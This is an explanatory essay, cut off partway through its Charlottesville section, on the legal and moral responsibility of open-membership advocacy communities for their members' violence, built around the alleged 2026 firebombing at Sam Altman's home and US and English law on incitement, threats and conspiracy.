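# Responsibility of open-membership advocacy communities for their members' actions

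## What an open community is and what it could answer for

An open-membership community is a group, chat server or forum that people can join without being selected. Campaigning movements rely on such communities because they want large numbers and have few staff. Occasionally a member commits violence, and people ask whether the community, its leaders or its other members share responsibility. Lawyers and philosophers have long worked on versions of this question, often about civil rights, anti-abortion or animal rights groups. In 2026 people began asking it about groups that campaign on artificial intelligence.

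### The attack of 10 April 2026

The target was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Villalobos (2026), the FBI agent who swore the affidavit in the federal case, describes the events in *Criminal Complaint*. At about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate and injured nobody. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document. In the document he had apparently explained his objections to AI, listed the names and addresses of executives and investors, and written that if he was going to advocate killing he "must lead by example".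 The affidavit mentions no group that sent or helped him.

The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists eleven state counts against the defendant, eight over the house and three over the office, though some reporters counted eight in all. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law can mean an incendiary device. Prosecutors will treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence shows that the defendant meant to change public policy or coerce officials, according to the US Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026).

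He pleaded not guilty in the state case on 5 May. Later that month, a judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public but allowed that he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. In June, police were still trying to find out whether he had acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that they wanted to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout, and who they thought might be a co-conspirator. The article does not connect her with any campaign group.

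On 8 July his lawyer said that he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but that the defence was not seeking it for the moment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether the evidence justifies a trial. No verdict had been reported by early December 2026, so the claims about what he did and his state of mind remain allegations.

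Moreno-Gama had a slight connection to PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023 that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. He had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years before the attack. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he posted 34 messages there and received a moderator's warning for one of them. He held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. He had also joined the online forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that protests outside AI companies' offices, but soon stopped posting there.

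### Degrees of involvement

Whether he was a "member" of PauseAI depends on what the word means. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that the group told CNN he was not a formal member. Yet PauseAI's page about volunteer teams says its onboarding team welcomes "new members who join through Discord". Both usages are natural, but an argument about responsibility can go wrong if it switches between them. Here "member" means anyone who has joined, and the useful information is how involved that person was.

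| Degree | What the person has done | What the group has done or knows |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | Joined a server or forum, perhaps without ever posting | Has a username |
| Regular poster | Takes part in discussion often | Knows some of the person's views, often without a real name |
| Event attendee | Came to a protest, a call or a social evening | Has met the person, or had the chance to |
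| Volunteer | Took on tasks | Has spoken to the person and assigned work |
| Organiser | Leads a team or a local group | Has handed over some authority |
| Officer or employee | Sits on the board or holds a paid post | Has put the person in a position to act for it |

The degrees do not form a strict order, since somebody can run a local group for years and hardly post. But further down the table, the group has made more decisions about the person, and the person can do more in its name. At PauseAI the important step is between the third and fourth rows. Anyone can enter the server, but PauseAI says that somebody who signs up as a volunteer is supposed to get a one-to-one call and then an invitation to join a local group or a team. Each team has its own leader and a private channel.

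Moreno-Gama seems never to have got that far. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that he "didn't get any further in onboarding". He posted 34 messages in two years, about a third of what the whole server averages in a day, which places him a little above someone who only holds an account.

Goldman also describes a case involving a group's co-founder. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers informed police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at its offices. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025. Whether or not the callers were right, a founder's conduct raises questions about a group that an occasional poster's conduct does not.

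### Who can be sued

A court can give judgment only against a person, which in law means a human being or an organisation with a legal existence of its own. A Discord server is a set of chat channels on a company's platform, so it is not a person in this sense. The people who set up a server decide who may stay, but the company can also remove users. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Discord itself banned Moreno-Gama for "off-platform behavior". Somebody with a complaint about a server has to find whoever runs it, which may be a charity or a single administrator. The same is true of forums such as LessWrong, a discussion site on reasoning and AI risk, and the EA Forum, which serves the effective altruism movement. Both are websites run by nonprofit organisations.

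An informal group, such as a dozen people with a name, a banner and a shared chat, is what lawyers call an unincorporated association. Under the older English and American rule, a claimant could not sue such a group in its own name and had to sue its members individually. Many American states, including California, now let claimants sue the association itself. California also protects members of a nonprofit association from its debts when membership is the only ground for holding them liable.

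A movement is even more loosely organised. In 2017 a federal judge in Louisiana dismissed an injured police officer's claim against "Black Lives Matter" because a social movement cannot be sued. His claim against one organiser continued for years afterwards. When there is no organisation to sue, claimants commonly turn to whichever individuals they can identify and find.

Incorporation changes who is liable for a community's debts. Stichting PauseAI, the body behind the global PauseAI server, is a Dutch foundation established in February 2024. It has charitable tax status and an unpaid board of three, named in PauseAI's *Legal Information*. According to *The stichting*, by the Dutch business register KVK, a foundation is liable for its own debts, and its directors do not ordinarily pay them from private money except in cases of mismanagement. That protection covers only the organisation's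 debts, so an officer who personally helped an attacker would be liable for doing so, whatever the legal form.

Under Dutch law, a foundation also differs from an association in having no members. This came up in *Legal entitiy / entities for PauseAI*, the thread on the group's server about which legal form to choose. So nobody, including the chairman, is legally a member of PauseAI's global body, and we can infer little from the fact that Moreno-Gama was not one.

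Several organisations also share the PauseAI name. According to PauseAI, national groups typically have their own legal entity, while the global body provides services such as the Discord server. PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and Elmore stressed to Goldman that the server on which the accused posted was distinct from her group's organising channels. A complaint about how that server was run would probably go to the Dutch foundation, and one about a protest in Washington to the American organisation.

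### Four questions

When people say that a community "bears responsibility" for an attack, they may mean any of four things.

1. *Is the group liable?* This is a legal question about the past: can a court punish the group, or make it pay damages?
2. *Is the group to blame?* This is a moral question about the past, and it assumes that the group is the sort of thing that can be blamed, over and above the people in it. A foundation whose board meets and takes decisions is a better candidate than a server full of strangers.
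3. *Are the other members to blame?* This has to be settled person by person, and the answer for a founder may be different from the answer for somebody who joined last week to read the news channel.
4. *What must the group do from now on?* This is a question of duty, and it arises even if the answer to all the others is no.

The answers can differ. An employer can be liable for damages for an employee's wrong without being to blame itself. A speaker can be to blame for reckless talk that no American court may punish. A charity can lose its savings in a lawsuit even though nearly all its volunteers behaved well.

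Much of the argument after the April attack did not separate the four questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both PauseAI and Stop AI, asked in Goldman's article how long "the people fueling AI panic" expected to avoid responsibility for radicalisation. She is mainly assigning blame, and more to speakers than to any organisation. PauseAI wrote in its statement that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. That is true, and a fair reply to anyone who blames the group merely because the accused had an account. It does much less to answer the fourth question, because a group that cannot control everyone may still be able to do something about the people it has noticed.

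### Crimes, civil claims and states of mind

Liability can be criminal or civil. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can ask for prison. In a civil case an injured person sues for money or a court order and usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. One event can lead to both. The cases against Moreno-Gama described above are criminal, but a claim against a group for failing to prevent violence would nearly always be civil, since criminal law seldom applies to people who merely failed to stop someone.

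Most liability also depends on the person's mental state. American lawyers usually work with four mental states from the Model Penal Code, an influential template for criminal statutes. Suppose someone writes on a campaign server that he will be outside an executive's house on Friday with petrol, and asks for the street number. Another member replies with it.

- She acts with *purpose* if she wants the house to burn.
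- She acts with *knowledge* if she does not care about the house but is practically certain that her answer will help him burn it.
- She is *reckless* if she thinks he may be joking, sees a serious chance that he is not, and answers anyway.
- She is *negligent* if the danger never occurs to her, although any reasonable person reading the message would have seen it.

Serious crimes tend to require one of the first two. Attempted murder in California requires an intent to kill, so the case may depend heavily on the weeks of planning that prosecutors allege and the psychosis that the defence describes. Negligence is rarely enough for a crime but is the usual basis of civil claims for injury. An organisation has no mind of its own, so courts look at what the people acting for it knew and wanted.

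In the United States, the First Amendment limits this liability. It protects speech and association from the government, and since the 1960s the Supreme Court has applied it to civil damages as well as criminal punishment, because a court, which is part of the government, enforces the award. A person injured after a fiery speech therefore cannot win simply by showing that the speech contributed to the injury. The speech must fall within a narrow exception, such as incitement or a true threat.

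The First Amendment does not bind private groups, which may ban whom they like from their servers, or a Dutch court hearing a claim against a Dutch foundation. It also does not settle moral questions, because lawful speech can still be morally wrong.

### Another person's free act

These rules rest on a principle about causes. If one person does something and a second person then freely and deliberately uses the situation to do harm, lawyers normally trace the harm only to the second person. In the classic account by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, a voluntary act by someone who understands what he is doing breaks the chain of causation. A shop that sold the kerosene used in a firebombing contributed to the fire, but almost nobody would say that the shop burned the house. Ordinary moral judgement follows the same principle, which is the main reason why having shared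 a server with an attacker does not make anyone answerable for the attack.

The principle has limits. It does not protect people who urged, agreed to or helped with the wrong, because they answer for their own part in it. It gives little protection to someone whose duty was to guard against that very act. A decorator who leaves a client's front door unlocked, for example, cannot avoid responsibility by pointing to the burglar's free choice. The principle also weakens when the second person was not acting freely, as with a small child or someone who is delusional.

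The last of these could matter in the April case. Goldman reports Weiss-Blatt's argument that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. If the defence is right about the psychosis, it becomes harder to hold Moreno-Gama solely responsible. But reducing his responsibility does not automatically make the server responsible. Somebody there would still have to have done something wrong or failed in a duty, and it matters a great deal what they could have known about his condition. Courthouse News reports that his lawyer told the court he began seeing a psychiatrist only in February 2026, about two months before the attack. PauseAI says he had never attended one of its events.

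## Incitement and the responsibility of speakers

People in a community can do wrong before an attack by saying something that moves a member to violence. The words may come in a leader's speech, on the group's website or in a single chat message, and it matters who said them. American law protects almost all such speech, with exceptions that depend mainly on the speaker's state of mind and how soon the violence would follow.

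### The Brandenburg test

The American rule on incitement comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The film showed twelve hooded figures, some carrying guns, around a burning cross, and the leader saying that if the government went on suppressing white people "there might have to be some revengeance taken". An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 state law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. The law also banned assembling with a group formed to teach that doctrine, so a person could break it by attending a meeting.

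The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. A state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking, it held, only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and also "likely to incite or produce such action". A prosecutor has to prove every part of this:

- *Intent.* The speaker must be aiming at lawless action. Someone who is merely careless about how an audience will react does not meet this requirement, and neither does someone who describes a danger in the hope that people will write to their representatives.
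- *Imminence.* The action must be about to happen. This excludes a book arguing that violence will one day be necessary.
- *Likelihood.* Listeners must be likely to do it. A man who shouts for a riot in an empty square is not guilty of incitement, even if he means every word.

It is therefore legal to argue that violence is morally necessary. The Court distinguished such teaching from "preparing a group for violent action and steeling it to such action". A forum thread on whether sabotaging a data centre could ever be justified is protected, but a meeting to hand out maps and bolt cutters probably isn't.

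Justice Douglas wrote separately about an older test, "clear and present danger", which the Court had used to uphold convictions for speaking against the First World War. He quoted a 1925 dissent by Oliver Wendell Holmes: "Every idea is an incitement." Holmes meant that people who believe an idea tend to act on it. If that tendency were enough to justify punishment, the government could punish nearly any serious political claim.

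Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to a much more volatile situation. Between 100 and 150 anti-war demonstrators had blocked a street at Indiana University, and the sheriff had just pushed them back to the kerb. Gregory Hess, standing off the road, said loudly, "We'll take the fucking street later", or possibly "again". The sheriff arrested him, and the Indiana courts upheld his conviction for disorderly conduct, finding that he had meant to incite the crowd and was likely to succeed.

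The Supreme Court disagreed. At best, Hess was counselling "present moderation", and at worst he was advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time". He had addressed nobody in particular, and the majority saw no evidence that he meant to cause immediate disorder. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the majority had merely preferred its own reading of the facts. He wrote that a man who says this loudly while facing a crowd could well be calling for more or less immediate action, and that the trial court had been entitled to think so. His complaint is reasonable, but the majority's reading became the precedent.

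If a remark to a crowd that had been blocking the road minutes earlier did not meet the imminence requirement, an ordinary message on a chat server will hardly ever do so. People may read it days later and in another country. Moreno-Gama allegedly planned his attack for weeks, so a general post that he read before setting out would be very unlikely to meet the test. The clearest online exception would be live encouragement, for instance if viewers had told him to throw the bottle while he was broadcasting from outside the house.

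In 1982 the Court applied the test to a civil claim as well, in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, a case about speeches during a civil rights boycott.

### Threats

The law gives threats less protection. A true threat is a statement conveying that the speaker means to commit unlawful violence, and the word "true" distinguishes it from jokes and exaggeration. A statement can be a true threat even if nobody acts on it, because the fear it causes is itself a harm.

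The U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) settled what a speaker must have had in mind to be convicted of making threats. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer he had never met. She blocked him repeatedly, but he kept opening new accounts. Some messages were banal, some suggested that he was watching her, and some were hostile ("Staying in cyber life is going to kill you"). She stopped walking alone and cancelled performances. Colorado convicted him under a standard that required only that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening.

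The Supreme Court set the judgment aside. It accepted that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient, not on what its author thinks. But it reasoned that if people could go to prison for misjudging how others would hear them, they would avoid saying some lawful things. Prosecutors must therefore show at least recklessness, meaning that the speaker knew others could take the words as threatening violence and sent them anyway.

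In *Counterman*, the Court held that recklessness is enough for threats, but that incitement requires something like purpose or knowledge. Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, explained that incitement is commonly "a hair's-breadth away from political 'advocacy'", especially in protests against the government. The Court had failed to protect such advocacy earlier in the twentieth century, and a strong intent requirement was a way to avoid repeating the mistake. *Counterman* therefore became an argument in the Louisiana police officer's lawsuit against a protest organiser, which rested on negligence. The justices disagreed about threats. Justice Sotomayor would have left open whether recklessness is enough for threats in general, though she thought it was not. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the reasonable-person standard was enough.

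A member of a campaign server who writes "I'm going to burn his house down" may be liable for making a threat even if he meant it as a joke, provided he realised that people might believe him. Members who only read the message have not made a threat themselves.

### The "Nuremberg Files"

A group can also make a threat without using threatening words, according to *Planned Parenthood v. American Coalition of Life Activists*, a 2002 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

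In March 1993 a gunman killed David Gunn, a Florida doctor who performed abortions, after activists had circulated "wanted" posters with his photograph and address. A second doctor, George Patterson, was shot dead that August, and Paul Hill murdered a third, John Britton, in July 1994. Posters had also named Patterson and Britton. Many anti-abortion activists condemned the killings, and those who refused to split off and formed the American Coalition of Life Activists.

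In January 1995 the coalition published a poster headed "GUILTY" that named thirteen doctors as "the Deadly Dozen", gave some of their home addresses and offered a $5,000 reward for information leading to their arrest, conviction and loss of licence. The next day the FBI offered the doctors protection and advised them to wear bulletproof vests. A second poster, about a doctor named Robert Crist, followed in August. The coalition also compiled the "Nuremberg Files", which a sympathiser put on a website that opened in January 1997. The site listed about 200 people as "abortionists". According to its key, a name in black meant the person was still working, a name in grey meant they were wounded, and a name struck through meant they were dead.

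Four doctors and two clinics sued under a federal law that forbids threats of force against people who provide abortions. A jury awarded them compensation and $108.5 million in punitive damages. A panel of three appeal judges overturned the verdict, but a larger panel restored it by six votes to five and sent the punitive damages back for reconsideration.

The majority agreed that the posters contained no threatening language but found a threat in the pattern of events. Three times, someone had killed a doctor after a poster named him, and the coalition knew how the next person named would understand its own posters. The First Amendment would have protected the coalition if it had merely endorsed or encouraged other people's violence. It also protected most of the website, where only the scorecard, as applied to the doctors who were also on the posters, counted as a threat.

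Judge Kozinski, dissenting, argued that a threat must warn of harm that the speaker controls. Telling a man that he will be mugged if he goes out after dark is a threat only if the speaker or his friends will do the mugging. Of the three murderers, only Hill had helped make the poster that named his victim. One of the doctors had testified that what frightened her was being identified to violent strangers. In his view, the posters were at most a call for others to attack, and since no attack was imminent, Brandenburg protected them.

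Kozinski seems right that the doctors were mainly afraid of strangers. The majority answered that the coalition deliberately used those strangers to frighten people out of their work. This also explains how the defendants could be liable despite the principle that one person's free act breaks the chain of causation, since the doctors were suing over the intimidation, not the murders. After *Counterman*, the court's definition of a threat, based on what a reasonable person would foresee, is no longer enough by itself. The result would probably survive, though, because the trial judge found that every defendant had specifically intended to threaten.

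For other movements, this case implies that violence by strangers can change the meaning of a group's own material. One firebombing is not a pattern like the one in this case, and no poster is known to have preceded it. But Moreno-Gama allegedly carried a list of executives' names and addresses, and if a campaign group published such a list today, people who know of that allegation would read it.

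### A law without imminence

England has no imminence requirement. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Inchoate offences* (an inchoate offence is preparing, attempting or encouraging another crime), three statutory crimes replace the common-law crime of incitement for offences committed after 1 October 2008. Section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, in the part headed *Encouraging or assisting crime*, applies to anyone who does an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Under section 45, it is enough to believe that the offence will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it. Prosecutors can bring these charges even if nobody commits the crime.

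| Rule | What the speaker must have in mind | Must violence be imminent? | Must it be likely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incitement, US | Purpose or knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| True threat, US | Recklessness about how others will take it | No | No |
| Section 44, England | Intention to encourage or assist the crime | No | No |
| Section 45, England | Belief that the crime will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it | No | No |

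If a member posts in earnest that somebody should set fire to an executive's house next spring, the post is very probably protected speech in the United States and very probably a crime in England. Dutch law, which is relevant to the foundation behind PauseAI's server, also punishes public incitement to crime without requiring that the crime be imminent.

English law does not punish people simply for foreseeing trouble. Foresight of consequences is not enough to establish intention under section 44 of the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, according to the Act's official notes. A separate offence of encouraging terrorism, created in 2006, does cover reckless speakers, but only if the public is likely to take their words as encouragement, for instance because the words glorify an attack. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone, and realises that a few listeners could turn violent, commits no crime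 under any of these rules, which leaves open whether that person is partly to blame.

### Who blamed whose rhetoric

The argument became serious in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over fears about Sam Kirchner. Stop AI said he had made statements renouncing non-violence and had assaulted a member who refused him access to funds. It blamed him alone, saying he had "betrayed our core values".

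In Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt blamed the way the movement talks. Her evidence is mostly the group's own words, including the slogan "AI Will Kill Us All". Kirchner had said on a podcast in 2024 that a criminal record doesn't matter "if we're going to be dead here pretty soon". His fellow organiser Guido Reichstadter had written that if people treated AI developers with precautions proportional to the danger, "many would have a bullet put through their head". After Kirchner disappeared, the podcast's host, John Sherman, deleted the episode and publicly begged him not to use violence, saying it would "fail miserably".

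After the firebombing in April 2026, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers" should look at "what they have helped incite", as reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. A general warning about extinction is not incitement in the legal sense, and Krishnan was presumably using the word loosely. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, criticised "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI without naming a side. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Others replied to Krishnan that AI executives have often warned of disaster themselves.

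Agustín Covarrubias co-directs Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI. He thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community, but acknowledged that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a justification of extreme action. He said that preventing radicalisation had to be a continuous effort.

Jordyn Abrams, in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This correlation is some evidence that fear of technology leads people to support violence, but it doesn't settle the matter. People who already approve of violence may be more inclined to fear technology, or something else, such as distrust of institutions, may lead to both. Approving of violence in a survey is also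 very different from committing it.

Fear of technology is also different from fear of extinction. Abrams traces modern anti-technology extremism to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who wanted to abolish industrial society. Days before the April attack, somebody fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and he found a note reading "No data centers" under his doormat. Residents usually complain about data centres because of noise and electricity bills. A research group at Princeton counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policies or data centres. If these cases are part of the same problem, extinction talk cannot be its only cause.

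The AI industry may also be contributing to extremism. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is inevitable and will disrupt their lives.

### Does an alarming claim make the speaker share the blame?

The case against people who warn of extinction is more often implied than spelled out. It seems to go like this:

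1. The claim that AI may kill everyone is alarming enough to make extreme acts look justified.
2. Speakers can foresee that a few listeners will act on it violently.
3. Those speakers could have spoken otherwise.
4. Anyone who foreseeably contributes to violence, and could have avoided doing so, shares the blame for it.

So people who make the claim share the blame when a listener attacks somebody.

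The claim that AI could cause human extinction is alarming, but the usual reply is that it may be true, and that people should be alarmed by a true warning of deadly danger. Someone who smells gas should tell the whole building, even if one neighbour is excitable. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence about AI. Weiss-Blatt considers the extinction story misleading, so for her the warnings carry a risk and bring no benefit. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten will weigh the same words quite differently. Much of the dispute over rhetoric is therefore about whether the danger exists, and the two sides are unlikely to agree on the rhetoric until they agree on the danger. Speakers who repeat the claim without having looked into it are harder to defend than either side, because they expose others to a risk for the sake of something they cannot support.

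Alarm alone does not justify an attack. To go from "AI may kill everyone" to throwing a firebomb, a listener must also believe that the attack will reduce the danger, that lawful methods cannot, and that it is permissible to kill a person for this purpose. Each of these beliefs can be false even if the warning is true. Burning the top of a gate, for example, did not slow down any research.

The violence is foreseeable in the sense that if enough people hear a frightening claim, some of them will be dangerous. After the scare over Kirchner and the April attack, campaigners can't plausibly say that the possibility of violence never occurred to them. But violence is equally foreseeable from claims that abortion is murder, that farming tortures animals or that a government is committing war crimes. A rule that blamed speakers for violence they could foresee in this way would cover most moral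 criticism of anything serious.

On the usual view, a listener who freely chooses to carry out an attack is answerable for it. That view is weaker if he was psychotic, but a public speaker cannot adjust every sentence to delusions that nobody has told her about. If she is talking to one man and can see that he is losing his grip on reality, however, it could be reckless to tell him something she may properly say to a lecture hall.

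The speaker could have kept quiet, but if the danger is real, silence would leave people unable to do anything lawful about it. She could also have made the same claim in different words without giving up much. The argument is strongest on this second point, though as an objection to her wording rather than to her claim.

Altman and other industry leaders have also said that AI could bring mass destruction. If making that claim were enough for a share of the blame, Altman would be partly to blame for the attack on his own home, which hardly anyone believes. His remarks do not excuse anything a campaigner has said, but they suggest that the claim alone isn't what makes some rhetoric worse than other rhetoric.

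The argument's last step also needs correcting. A journalist who truthfully reports a crime may foresee that a reader will take revenge, but we don't normally blame her for the revenge. People share the blame when they contribute to harm without good reason. A sincere and well-founded warning has a good reason, so the conclusion does not follow for people who merely make the claim.

### How the claim is put

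Speakers can still be responsible for an attack if they supply the beliefs a listener needs to get from the warning to the attack, so their wording matters a great deal. "AI may cause human extinction" is a prediction. Kirchner wanted a prosecutor to charge OpenAI's executives with "attempted murder of eight billion people", and Reichstadter said of the company, "These people want to see you dead." These are accusations about what particular people intend. Most people accept that one may use force to stop a murderer in the act, so a listener who takes the accusations literally is already close to thinking that force is allowed. The accusations are also almost certainly false, since even reckless developers don't want everyone dead.

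Reichstadter's remark about bullets goes further. An American court would probably protect it, because it did not call for imminent action or name anyone. It is still hard to defend morally, because it encourages the thought that killing developers would be a proportionate response, and he could have expressed even extreme fear of AI without it.

Telling a large audience that certain people are murdering their children is reckless even if no attack follows, though the speaker is much less to blame than an attacker would be. If someone does attack, it also matters whether he had heard the claim. The published evidence does not show that Moreno-Gama was acting on anything Stop AI's organisers said.

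A speaker who believes the claim should also say how likely she thinks extinction is and how unsure she is, since "may" and "will" call for different responses. If she thinks time is short, she should say what people can still lawfully do, because listeners who think nothing lawful can work have less reason to stay within the law. She can call the developers wrong, or even reckless, without calling them killers, and she doesn't need to publish where they live.

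A speaker should also condemn violence and explain why it is wrong. A bare disclaimer does not achieve much. Stop AI described itself as non-violent, yet by its own account one of its founders renounced that principle. A frightened listener will want to know why he should not attack the people responsible if everyone's life is at stake. Part of the answer is that violence would fail, since several companies in several countries are building these systems and an attack on one executive would mostly discredit the people trying to regulate them. But that reason alone may not dissuade someone who has a plan he expects to work. He also needs to hear that killing a person over a disputed prediction would be wrong even if the plan succeeded.

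## Conspiracy and aiding

People can be legally responsible for another person's violence if they agreed with him to commit a crime or helped him commit it, even if they never publicly urged it. The First Amendment gives them much less protection than it gives advocates, because two people who agree to burn down a building are not advocating anything.

### What counts as an agreement

A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit an unlawful act. Under the main federal statute, prosecutors must prove that the agreement existed, that the defendant knew its aim and joined in order to achieve it, and that at least one of the conspirators took a step towards it. Open Casebook's *Conspiracy* describes the last requirement as a minimal hurdle, and a step as trivial as buying a padlock may be enough. The crime is then complete, even if the police arrest everyone before they carry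 out the plan. Some federal conspiracy laws don't require a step at all.

Jurors may infer an agreement from the way people acted together, even if nobody signed anything or said "I agree". They may not infer it merely from someone's knowledge of a plan, since a person can know about a plan and disapprove or not care.

A civil claim for conspiracy works in a similar way, except that an act done under the agreement must have injured someone. Each conspirator can then owe damages for the injury, including those who were not present.

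The criminal counterpart is the Pinkerton rule, which comes from a 1946 U.S. Supreme Court case about two brothers, Walter and Daniel Pinkerton, who had conspired to evade tax on whiskey. The Court upheld Daniel's conviction for offences Walter committed, even though Daniel was in prison during some of them. As the Third Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, restated the rule, a conspirator can be responsible for a partner's crimes without taking part in them or knowing of them, provided the crimes furthered the conspiracy and the conspirator could have foreseen them.

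Many lawyers dislike this rule because it can make a conspirator guilty of attempted murder if she should have foreseen the attempt, a standard close to negligence, while someone charged on her own must have intended to kill. The Model Penal Code rejects the rule for similar reasons, and many states do not follow it. Its defenders reply that groups are more dangerous than individuals and that the person who planned a crime often takes care to be elsewhere when it happens. In 2016, England's highest court moved away from liability based on foresight, holding in *R v Jogee* that foreseeing a partner's further crime is only evidence of intending it.

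### Seven people and a door

Suppose six people in a private chat agree to block the entrance to an AI company's office on Monday morning and to stay when the police tell them to leave. One of them buys bicycle locks. On Monday, another of the six, Carl, brings a knife and stabs a guard who pulls at the locks. A seventh person, Rosa, has read every message in the chat but never written one.

All six are guilty of conspiring to trespass, and those who turned up are guilty of trespassing. Carl is guilty of the stabbing. Whether the other five are also guilty of it under the Pinkerton rule depends mostly on what they had read and written beforehand. Carl stabbed the guard to keep the door blocked, so the crime furthered the plan. If the group had agreed to go limp when touched and nobody had mentioned weapons, a jury would probably find the stabbing unforeseeable. If Carl had written a week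 earlier that he would bring a blade in case the guards got rough, and the others went ahead anyway, they would be at serious risk of being convicted of it too. If he had instead stabbed the guard over an old debt, the crime would have had nothing to do with the plan, and only he would be guilty of it.

Rosa is not a conspirator, because she agreed to nothing. American law doesn't generally require people to report a crime they have heard about, though one may think she behaved badly. Her legal position would change if she had answered a question about when the guards change shift. A prosecutor could use even a thumbs-up under the plan as evidence against her.

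Suppose that one of the six, Dana, sees Carl's message about the blade on Sunday and wants no part of it. To withdraw, she has to act against the plan and make that known, either by telling the others she is out or by going to the police. Staying home on Monday is not enough. In federal court, she would have to prove that she withdrew. Withdrawing frees her from responsibility for the stabbing, but she is still guilty of the original conspiracy because somebody bought the locks before she left. The Model Penal Code would excuse her from that as well only if she had prevented the blockade. The sensible course, legally and otherwise, is to tell the chat and also warn someone who can protect the guard.

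### The campaign against Huntingdon

Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty, or SHAC, set out to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested products on animals for other firms. Its supporters also targeted people who worked for Huntingdon's insurers, customers and other business partners. SHAC's American website published the names and home addresses of targets and reported what had happened to them.

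The site attributed the illegal acts to "anonymous activists" and denied that the organisation took part in them. According to FindLaw's *A First Amendment Challenge to Animal Activists' Convictions*, it also congratulated the activists ("Keep up the good work!"). It reproduced a list of twenty tactics, including physical assault, and added, "Now don't go getting any funny ideas!" It advised readers to destroy evidence and encrypt their email.

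In 2006 a jury in New Jersey convicted the organisation and six individuals, including its president, its campaign coordinator and the person who ran the website, of conspiring to violate a federal law that protected businesses using animals. It also convicted some of them of stalking. The six received prison sentences of one to six years. The Third Circuit upheld the convictions in 2009, by two votes to one, in *United States v. Fullmer*.

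The judges accepted that much of the website was lawful. FindLaw reports that they were troubled by a series of posts coordinating "electronic civil disobedience", in which supporters overwhelmed a company's computers and fax machines at a set time. Such posts are close to planning an action in a meeting. The prosecution also had evidence that the defendants used encryption and programs for wiping hard drives. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. appeals court upholds convictions of animal-rights activists charged under terrorism statute* (2009) quotes Judge Julio Fuentes, who thought this indicated that they knew they risked prosecution.

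One defendant, Joshua Harper, had mainly given speeches. The majority said that the government could not punish him for those speeches, but that a jury could treat them, together with the other evidence, as a sign that he had joined the conspiracy. This result is uncomfortable because a campaigner's constitutionally protected speech can be used as evidence against him at trial.

Judge Michael Fisher dissented on the narrower ground that the statute protected businesses that used animals, and he saw no evidence of an agreement to physically disrupt Huntingdon itself rather than the firms that dealt with it. He may have been right about the statute, but Congress had by then replaced it with one that also covers firms connected to such businesses.

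SHAC's disclaimers did little to protect its leaders, since readers could tell from the jokes beside them that they weren't serious. The leaders could be held responsible without committing vandalism themselves because they chose the targets and helped schedule the online attacks.

### Charlottesville

In August 2017 white nationalist groups held the "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. On the second day James Alex Fields drove his car into a crowd of counter-protesters, killing Heather Heyer and injuring others. Nine people sued 23 individuals and organisations, mostly for conspiracy.

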